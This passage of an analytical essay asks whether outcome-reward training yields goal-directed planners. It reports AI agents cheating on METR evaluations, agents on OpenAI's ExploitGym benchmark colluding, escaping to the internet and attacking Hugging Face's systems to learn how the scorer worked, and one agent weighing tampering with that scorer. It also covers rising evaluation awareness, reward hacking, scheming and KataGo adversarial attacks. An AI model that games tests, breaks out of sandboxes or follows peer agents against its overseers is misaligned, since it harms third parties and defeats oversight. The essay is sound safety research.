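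This link no longer holds when results are added up over many questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of its attempts at a set of ten questions. If it always fails the same two and gets the other eight right, its incoherence is 0. If it fails each of the ten one time in five, its incoherence is 0.8. The measure therefore distinguishes a model with two fixed misconceptions from one that occasionally errs on any question.

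Having more answer options can also raise incoherence. Under squared error, a model that is wrong three quarters of the time on a four-option question has an incoherence of 0.25 if its wrong answers are always the same option, but 0.5 if it guesses evenly among all four. The researchers also asked the leading models for a probability for each option. An unsure model can then give 50% to each of two options every time, and its error counts as bias because the answer never changes.

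The main results use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a logarithmic measure of error, instead of squared error, but the difficulty remains. If a model names one option outright, the KL version with the paper's settings gives 0, about 0.95 and almost exactly 1 for the three rows of the table. So this version can still rise just because a model has improved, particularly if the model improves by a similar amount on every question. Hägele and colleagues report that squared error and KL gave qualitatively similar results in their experiments.

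### What happened as models reasoned for longer

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tests included science questions from GPQA, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations relevant to safety. They also included SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result.

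The researchers grouped the questions by how much reasoning a model produced for each one. Incoherence rose with reasoning length on all these tasks. On SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead of tokens, errors also became less consistent as models took more actions.

Questions that draw long reasoning are usually harder, and models got fewer of them right. In the two-option example, a higher error rate alone would lower incoherence, so the formula alone doesn't explain the increase in incoherence. The increase might still come from the difficulty of the questions rather than the length of the reasoning. To separate the two, the team split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, while accuracy was similar in both halves.

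Raising the reasoning budget, the setting that controls how much a model may think, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and naturally long attempts.

Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence more reliably. In theory, averaging four answers cuts variance to a quarter and leaves bias unchanged. For the model that is wrong one time in five, variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. The team confirmed the pattern with o4-mini, using averages of up to 32 answers. They point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and start again.

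### What happened as models grew

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors were also more consistent on easy MMLU questions. But on the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest questions.

Errors in the answer key could explain part of the improvement on easy questions. The calculation assumes there are none. If the key were wrong on a few questions, a very good model would answer them correctly every time and the grader would mark it wrong every time, which the calculation would count as pure bias.

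The researchers also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a hand-written optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers interpret this as the models learning the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

This experiment provides little evidence about the effects of outcome reward, because the transformers learned by next-token prediction from recorded steps and received no reward for reaching the lowest point. They also always chose their most probable token, so the variance came from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task.

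Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They accept that this depends on developers rewarding the right thing. They think none of their tasks had a seriously misspecified reward, and they worry that with such a reward, bias would come to dominate the errors as models improved.

### The criticisms and the replies

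The most detailed criticism came from RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He mainly objects that the paper moves between a technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is incoherent in the technical sense, but it makes almost no errors, and he sees no reason to conclude that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal effectively.

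One of the researchers conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise description. The team rewrote parts of its blog post and apologised for writing it hastily. In a longer reply on RobertM's post, a researcher defended the underlying idea, arguing that when such a model goes wrong, it goes wrong differently each time, so its copies are less likely to pursue the same bad outcome together.

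RobertM also thinks the paper ignores schemers, systems that hide their real aims until they can act on them. The reply is that a schemer would consistently reach an outcome its developers didn't want, which counts as bias. But it would do so only if the test gave it a reason to act. While hiding, it would try to behave like an honest model, including making the same mistakes. RobertM makes a similar point.

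The two sides also disagree about the effect of model size. RobertM says that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. The researcher answers that incoherence clearly increases with intelligence in two of the three settings. One is the small imitation optimizer. The other is a survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, institutions, people and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Neither is good evidence about large language models, and the blog post now calls the relationship with size inconsistent.

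Comments on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published the survey, had already questioned the link between coherence and goal-directedness. One argues that an agent can look less coherent because it is more goal-directed and reacts less mechanically to whatever is in front of it.

In a theoretical passage, the paper argues that systems which optimize a fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that training does not pick systems at random. The researcher agreed and said this was the point, since developers have to work hard for every such property. The passage therefore gives no reason to think that outcome reward would fail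 to produce a planner.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the comparison of short and long attempts. For many questions, a short plausible argument might support only one or two of the options, while a longer one could support almost any. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The experiment doesn't rule out this reasonable alternative explanation.

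*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of something it read much earlier, never look for information it needed, or weigh everything correctly and still choose badly. The post predicts that the first cause explains most of the measure's increase with length. One could test this by repeating the important information just before the decision and seeing whether the error disappears, but the post reports no results.

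The main finding, that scattered errors grow faster than shared ones as tasks get harder, is real but modest. Some commenters thought it was obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but mistakes can also be consistent. People who share a misconception give the same wrong answer, and KataGo misjudged rings of stones in game after game. David Johnston, whose comments led RobertM to correct parts of his post, gives a fair assessment of the evidence. He argues that a capable system with a wrong objective should fail consistently, so inconsistent failures are evidence against that picture, but he calls the evidence extremely weak.

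In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the effect of long tasks their most robust result. The result covers models from the summer of 2025.

### What outcome reward changed

Some of these failures appear before any reward training. The pretrained Llama model contradicted itself on paired questions more often than a related instruction-tuned model did, so later training can't be the only cause. The comparison is inexact because the two models come from different releases.

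The collapse on long puzzles also occurs without reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude without thinking fell to zero accuracy on shorter puzzles than their reasoning counterparts did. Outcome reward seems to have extended the models' ability without removing its limit, much as it did in comparisons of base and trained models on mathematics problems.

Reward training is more likely to have introduced or amplified frequent changes of approach. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones in reasoning models but not in conventional ones. A model trained on outcomes may learn that switching approaches often rescues a failing attempt, and then switch too readily. This explanation is speculative, because the study compared different model families instead of one model before and after training. A model can also pick up the habit just by learning to predict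 another model's text. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned from text that DeepSeek-R1 had written, and it also improved with the penalty.

Lu and colleagues tested no base models for wandering, so its cause remains unclear. The cause of incoherence is also unclear. Hägele and colleagues compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3, but only on accuracy, which rose faster with size in the reasoning versions. The base and instruction-tuned versions had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of being allowed to think. Gemma 3 isn't a reasoning model of this kind, yet it shows a similar pattern on hard questions, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on long training with outcome reward.

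### More thinking and the same end

The second test is whether more deliberation removes mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows an unusually direct comparison because it can answer with or without thinking. A small thinking budget cut its rate of unfaithful pairs from 1.84% to 0.04%, but the rate rose slightly with a budget of 64,000 tokens. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the model had sometimes declined to answer for lack of information when its budget was smaller, but invented reasons to say yes or no when its budget was larger.

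Larger budgets also improved accuracy on science questions, and long reasoning let models solve medium-sized puzzles that they failed without it. These gains are evidence that the models do not rely on heuristics alone, but they are weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban agent's gains, because many of the tasks involve no choice between future outcomes. More space to write out steps also helps a model do long division, which involves no such choice.

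By contrast, when a model reasoned for longer than usual without being told to, its answers varied more and were about as accurate as before. Long reasoning is often a sign that the model is having trouble with a problem, and the extra text does not reliably help. This mixed pattern fits a planner whose judgement is good in some places and poor in others.

The fourth test, whether a system pursues the same end across contexts and repeated runs, is harder to apply. In most of these experiments the prompt supplies the end, such as choosing the right option, and incoherence measures how reliably the model reaches it. A system can make different mistakes on each run and still be pursuing the same end. Low incoherence doesn't prove that a system has a goal either. KataGo's mistakes about rings were highly consistent, but nobody thinks losing stones was its goal.

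The paired questions are more informative. When a model leans towards "no" for a whole type of question and produces arguments to fit, it behaves like a heuristic system, because its answer depends on the form of the question and not on the facts. Such cases made up a small minority of pairs even for the worst model, and fewer than one in 200 for the reasoning models in the table.

The safety questions come closest to testing whether a model has a goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected 30 times, and its choice between the two answers changed on almost every attempt. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. The result suggests that the model had no settled preference on that question, or none that it would state. But what a model writes about a hypothetical situation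 is weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools and a task to finish. Some agents have gone to considerable lengths to get a result, including cheating.

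## Agents that pursue an outcome persistently (2025 to 2026)

A planner should be able to work towards the same result for a long time and get around obstacles. Language-model agents got much better at this in 2025 and 2026. Some of the clearest examples come from agents that cheated, and these examples are hard to interpret.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. Its researchers find out how long people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to an agent. The 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long the agent itself runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

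The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to be reliable. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success double each time the task length is halved. Its odds are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. Its 99% horizon is only about 10 minutes.

The figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, are similar. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours.

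In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

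The agents did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Success rates are also lower on ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

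Naam calculates 80% horizons from such company data and gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He says horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might do the same task up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long.

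Long horizons show that agents can carry a task through many steps, which the models that failed at long puzzles in early 2025 often could not do. Long horizons are weaker evidence that agents can handle unfamiliar situations, because automatically checked software tasks resemble the tasks that developers train agents on with outcome reward. The agents are also weakest where such checks are hard to write.

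### Three scores for one model

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
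|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten 20-hour tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the agent's 50% horizon is below 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 20 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives a rate of 50% and a horizon of exactly 20 hours, but that estimate is based on only six attempts. In the real evaluation, leaving out cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

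METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the test to a scale that shows a person weighing 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. Sol's scores on other benchmarks followed the general trend, so METR did not think it was far ahead of other models.

Whether to count cheating as failure or success also depends on the goal of interest. Counting it as failure measures how well the model does the task as intended, while counting it as success measures how well the model gets a passing score by any means, which is closer to what outcome reward trains. A planner whose goal was the score would do much better on the second measure than on the first, as Sol did, but so would a model that had learned many tricks for passing tests. METR also notes that the prompt and the exact wording of a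 task can change how often a model cheats.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a better test of how an agent handles unfamiliar situations. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and manages what the model can remember. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

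| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns use the same network weights. Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the second harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Most of its failures in the Standard harness therefore probably came from losing earlier work rather than from failing to understand the games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol.

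One can still count the lower score against the model, because the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and choosing what to write down is part of the task. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with general, human-level ability should be able to solve the games under these conditions. But the gap is a warning to anyone testing for planning, because a system can plan well and still look incompetent if it loses its plan between moves.

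Astra's notes contain explicit plans. They record where objects are, how they interact and which actions to take in which order. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that tried actions at random until something worked would need far more of them.

In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat, modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra worked out the rules that the search needed and then wrote the search itself, whereas engineers wrote KataGo's. Part of the planning therefore ran outside the network, although the decision to build it came from the network.

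These results are strong evidence of competence in unfamiliar situations, but they have limits. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize stresses that they lack the real world's open-endedness. The games are also not adversarial, unlike the positions that defeated KataGo. ARC Prize adjusted the games' difficulty by testing them on people, and did not choose them to exploit Astra.

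### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them found a way to communicate with each other, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

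OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

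The agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and agreed on rules for using shared resources. One agent that had nearly used up its computing budget gave its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others information.

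Much of this began with impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks. But they had read about the benchmark online and thought an automatic scorer would also check how they got the answers.

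Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how this scorer worked. They used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The motives included getting information about the scorer or access to it in 97 cases, and finding solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. Understanding the scorer was the main motive in about 60. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. In July, Fortune (2026) had also described the agents as looking for answers, and a Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

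OpenAI writes that all this effort did not improve the agents' score. Its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had on the first day.

The details warrant caution. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the investigation and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They caught the model making errors and could not rule out deception. The agents on the board were a small part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. According to OpenAI, the ones that drove the incident had used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

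### A shortcut or a plan

Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing the intended task, can look like a habit. OpenAI gives the older example of an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. The agent didn't need to know what a race was or who was scoring it, because the reward had strengthened the turns that led to more targets. OpenAI adds that most reward hacks in current models are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website.

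One can read the Hugging Face incident the same way. Training had sometimes rewarded searching for hidden files and testing the limits of the tools, so the agents did more of this whenever they got stuck. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear account of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and only hoped to find something interesting. Many took an open job on the board without thinking much about whether it would help with their own task.

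On the other reading, the agents were planning with a false belief about the scorer, and much of what they did made sense given that belief. They worked out what the scorer would reject, looked for ways to meet its requirements and ran experiments to fill gaps in their information. Wijk and colleagues describe some agents making test submissions near the end of their budgets so that other agents could learn how the scorer ran and, ideally, whether the submission had passed. One test revealed part of how the scorer was run, but the agents seem not to have got most of what they hoped for from these tests. One agent considered tampering with the scoring. It estimated that this would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its own task in more than 20%, and it dropped the idea. This is close to the definition of a consequentialist planner, since the agent compared two actions by how well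 their likely results would serve its goal.

A reader commenting on a post by one of the investigators, republished from the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is still planning, even if the agents did not want to communicate or deceive anyone for its own sake.

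The two readings can both be right about different parts of the behaviour. The agents may have learned a habit of looking for a cheat when a task seems impossible, while the work that follows involves a good deal of planning. Unlike the boat-racing agent, they combined several new discoveries, in an order that no training example could have given them, to reach a place where they expected to find information, which a collection of simple tricks can't easily explain.

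The second reading's main weakness is that it relies on what the agents wrote. Chains of thought sometimes leave out the real reasons for an answer, and nobody edited an agent's stated expectations to see whether its actions changed, as researchers did with the Sokoban agents' plans. Still, the agents acted on their written plans over long periods, which is harder to explain if the text had no effect on their actions.

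### The same end over long runs

Two earlier tests directly examined whether agents keep pursuing a goal. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step is easy, but a run is very long. The best models usually made a profit, but every model failed badly in some runs, for example after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order.

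Arike and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift by giving agents an explicit goal and then exposing them to competing ones. Their best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to copy patterns from earlier in the run, as one would expect from a system that partly follows heuristics. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

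The Hugging Face agents ran for much longer and in a far less orderly setting. As a group, they kept pursuing one goal, getting a passing score on impossible tasks, and changed their methods when something blocked them. Early in July, OpenAI rebuilt the system that earlier agents had used to communicate, which incidentally erased their messages. By 8 July, newly started agents had found another way to communicate. This is fairly good evidence that the group's goal was stable.

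Individual agents were less steady. Some stopped working on their own task to gather access and information that might be useful to the group. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Others refused to take part, although they were copies of the same models. Agents also interfered with each other's work, and OpenAI writes that the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

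Context had an even larger effect. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. The weights were the same, so if the model has a fixed goal of passing tests at any cost, its context can largely suppress that goal. This fits shard theory, in which different situations activate different learned goals, better than it fits a planner that has the same goal everywhere. But such a planner might also behave well because it expects closer supervision, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

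So the agents act competently in new situations but do not consistently keep the same goal. The evidence for their competence in new situations needs a qualification, because OpenAI found that agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages during training since May, so the situation in July was not entirely new to the model.

### What changed during training

Most of this evidence comes from finished products, so it is hard to tell what outcome reward contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Astra also had a harness that tripled an earlier model's scores, and the Hugging Face agents had tools, huge budgets and other agents to work with. If outcome reward selects for planners, we would expect persistent agents, but a larger pretrained model with better memory might also be more persistent.

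Measurements during a single training run are more useful, because pretraining and model size stay the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during a reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI reports that complex cheating, detected by monitors that read the model's reasoning, became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model behind the Hugging Face incident. It mainly involved searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting system settings and probing the limits of tools. In one case, an agent copied a program it was supposed to recreate and received a high reward. Severe kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI writes that training reinforced the cheating, which may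 have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in its evaluations.

These results are the closest this evidence comes to a before-and-after comparison of outcome reward on agents, and they support the claim that outcome reward makes models attend more to how someone will score them. They don't show that it made the models better planners, because a model can notice that it is in a test, or search for hidden files, by recognising familiar features. There was also no comparison run with a different reward. OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training that taught agents to work in teams, so the choice of tasks mattered as well as the reward.

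Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose, because that was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine this question after future incidents, including whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

A rougher way to separate the causes is to look at how much pretraining improved over the same period. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Time horizons grew enormously in those years, which is evidence that something other than better text prediction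 made agents persistent.

The inference has weak points. Training after pretraining includes human feedback and imitation of good examples as well as outcome reward. Reasoning models also spend much more computation on each answer. Toby Ord, a researcher who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the flat stretch in the graph is a measurement artefact, but Zvi doubts this. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards, so the argument does not extend to Astra.

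The timing of progress doesn't single out outcome reward either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had thought a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a sudden jump in 2025. Developers did expand it, but he saw only a moderate acceleration, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 the year before.

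The agents' uneven abilities are clearer evidence of the role of reward. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, links the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. Agents lag where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If rewarding outcomes had produced a general ability to plan towards any goal, we would expect more of that ability to carry over to such work. But judging research also requires knowing which results would be valuable, and an excellent planner that estimated those values badly would fail at the same tasks.

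## How far the failures count against the claim

Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo was bound to have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go. Even a robust planner would have some, so exploitability alone doesn't show that KataGo is not a planner. That argument has to rest on how basic its mistake was and how easily a weak player could exploit it.

Being hard to exploit doesn't prove that an agent plans, either. Someone who chooses rock, paper or scissors by rolling a die plans nothing, but nobody can exploit them, because on average they win, draw and lose a third of the time each, whatever the opponent does. A player who works out the best reply from the opponent's past choices does plan, but an opponent who notices this can mislead and exploit that player.

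Tseng and colleagues define precisely the kind of failure that KataGo shows. They imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of a system's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The system is "human-robust" if the observer can never find a point where that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. None of the Go programs they tested was human-robust. But the definition doesn't depend on how a system chooses its moves, so a planner with one badly wrong belief could also fail to meet it.

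### Planning with bad estimates

The full KataGo program compares the results of different moves, so it does plan. Suppose it has to choose between saving its ring of stones and playing elsewhere. Its value head wrongly rates the ring as safe, so the search gives KataGo a 99% chance of winning if it plays elsewhere and 98% if it saves the ring, and KataGo plays elsewhere. If the true chances are 2% and 95%, KataGo would have saved the ring had it made the same comparison with the right numbers. On this view, KataGo plans soundly, and the mistake comes from its bad judgement of the position.

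People had a similar argument about the earlier passing attack in the comments on a forum post, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. One of the researchers pointed out that KataGo's network learns to imitate KataGo's search. The search avoids the passing mistake, so the researcher thought the network had been trained to avoid it too. A commenter replied that such positions might be too rare in training for the network to learn much from them.

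The commenter compared KataGo to someone driving on a road covered with realistic models of children, with a very few real children among them. A tired driver acting on instinct will eventually hit a child, while an alert one will notice that something is odd and check. The commenter didn't think this showed a fault in how people learn to drive. Likewise, KataGo's network supplies intuition, and the search is meant to catch its errors.

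This is a good defence of KataGo against the passing attack, because a little search prevents the mistake. It is much weaker against the ring attack, which often works even when KataGo searches a great deal.

A strong amateur player suggested a reason in a comment on another forum post, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*. People sometimes rely on what are effectively theorems. If two groups are racing to capture each other and one has 21 liberties to the other's 20, a person can tell which will win without playing out the 40 or so moves. The commenter suspects that Go programs can't find fully correct versions of such theorems. KataGo's search has to play out the moves or rely on the value head's estimates. If planning includes finding a general fact that makes a long search unnecessary, KataGo plans less well than a person does, and better estimates would hide this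 weakness without fixing it.

Bad estimates still seem to be the main problem. KataGo found the winning move in most of the shallower ring positions once it had searched enough, so its method of comparing moves works when the search reaches the capture. But engineers wrote the search, so this does little to support the claim about outcome reward. We also can't tell from the attack whether KataGo's network does any planning of its own.

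### Learning from a defeat

People have blind spots too, and we don't conclude from this that they can't plan. *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* suggests there is still an important difference, because even if someone found an easy way to trick a Go professional, the professional probably wouldn't fall for it twice. A commenter adds that other experts would hear about the trick, whereas a Go program will keep losing to it until someone retrains the program.

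Other commenters doubt that people adapt so well. Some people in abusive relationships fail to adapt even after their partners have manipulated them many times. Most people also never learn to beat ordinary chess programs, but this doesn't show that people lack general intelligence.

KataGo kept losing partly because its weights were frozen, which was a choice about how to use it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could update itself while an adversary is still learning to exploit it. But KataGo's developers did retrain it, and the new version beat the original adversary and then lost to rings of a slightly different shape. Frozen weights can't explain that loss. By contrast, Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring attack.

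KataGo learns much less from each example than a person does. This is a weakness, but it doesn't mean KataGo can't plan. Someone who can't form new memories might fall for the same Go trap every day and still be able to plan a route across town.

One commenter on the post sees a similar pattern in language models, which can learn something that usually works without really understanding it, and then repeat the same mistake. But the commenter would be very cautious about applying the Go result to other AI systems. A language-model agent can also keep notes about a failure and read them later, so it can adapt to some extent even with frozen weights.

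### Practising against a copy

The adversary could practise against an unchanging copy of its opponent, which no human player can do. A commenter on *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* considers this crucial, because nobody can systematically search a human mind for weaknesses in the same way.

Another commenter imagines a program that plays one Go professional, travels back in time and plays the same professional again, millions of times. A good amateur then studies the games. The amateur might discover that the professional has always misunderstood a certain type of position, or might find nothing useful. The commenter has no strong intuition about which would happen.

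The post's writer is willing to believe that some extremely strange sequence of moves could defeat a professional, perhaps by causing something like a seizure, but finds it hard to believe that another person could learn to use it fairly easily. Kellin Pelrine did learn to use the ring attack against KataGo, and also used it against Leela Zero.

In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the explainer's writer considers whether a win prepared with a computer belongs to the human player. The writer argues that nobody can memorise a complete tree of winning moves, so the computer has to provide something more compressed that the player can apply to many positions. If a human trainer provided the same thing, we would call it a tactic or an insight. The player would still have to learn it and work out when to use it.

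This is a good reason to think that the ring attack exploits a mistaken idea rather than noise in the network. Go players already knew of other weaknesses in strong programs, such as particular opening sequences, but programmers had fixed the ones they knew about in programs like KataGo. One of the researchers said in the same thread that the ring attack was the first known exploit to beat top programs consistently without repeating specific sequences, even when the programs used substantial search.

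Unlimited practice explains how the adversary could find KataGo's weakness, but not why the weakness was so simple. One would expect a robust planner's flaws to be much harder for a weak player to exploit.

### No matching text predictor

The claim is that outcome reward selects for planners more than predictive pretraining does, so a direct test must compare agents trained each way. The Go attacks don't provide this comparison. Their main targets learned by self-play, with policy heads that learned by imitating a search rather than by policy gradient.

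The closest Go equivalent of pretraining is the work of two other teams that Tseng and colleagues cite, who trained networks by supervised learning on games played by people and by convolutional programs. One of these networks, which combined convolution with a transformer, was still vulnerable to ring positions. A network can therefore have this weakness without being trained on its own wins and losses. But this network may have learned the weakness from the convolutional programs' games, so the result doesn't show what training on human games alone would have produced.

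A fairer test would start with a network that predicts human moves and then train a copy by rewarding only wins. Researchers could attack both versions with the same amount of computation. They would also have to account for the stronger play of the version trained on wins, perhaps by giving the other version more search. Even then, the test would show only which version is more robust. Researchers would have to examine both networks to find out which plans more.

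The failure may also have more to do with self-play than with reward. One of the researchers says in the comments on the explainer that some specialists in multi-agent systems consider the exploitability of simple self-play "textbook level material". If they are right, training the same network against more varied opponents might make it more robust without making it plan more.

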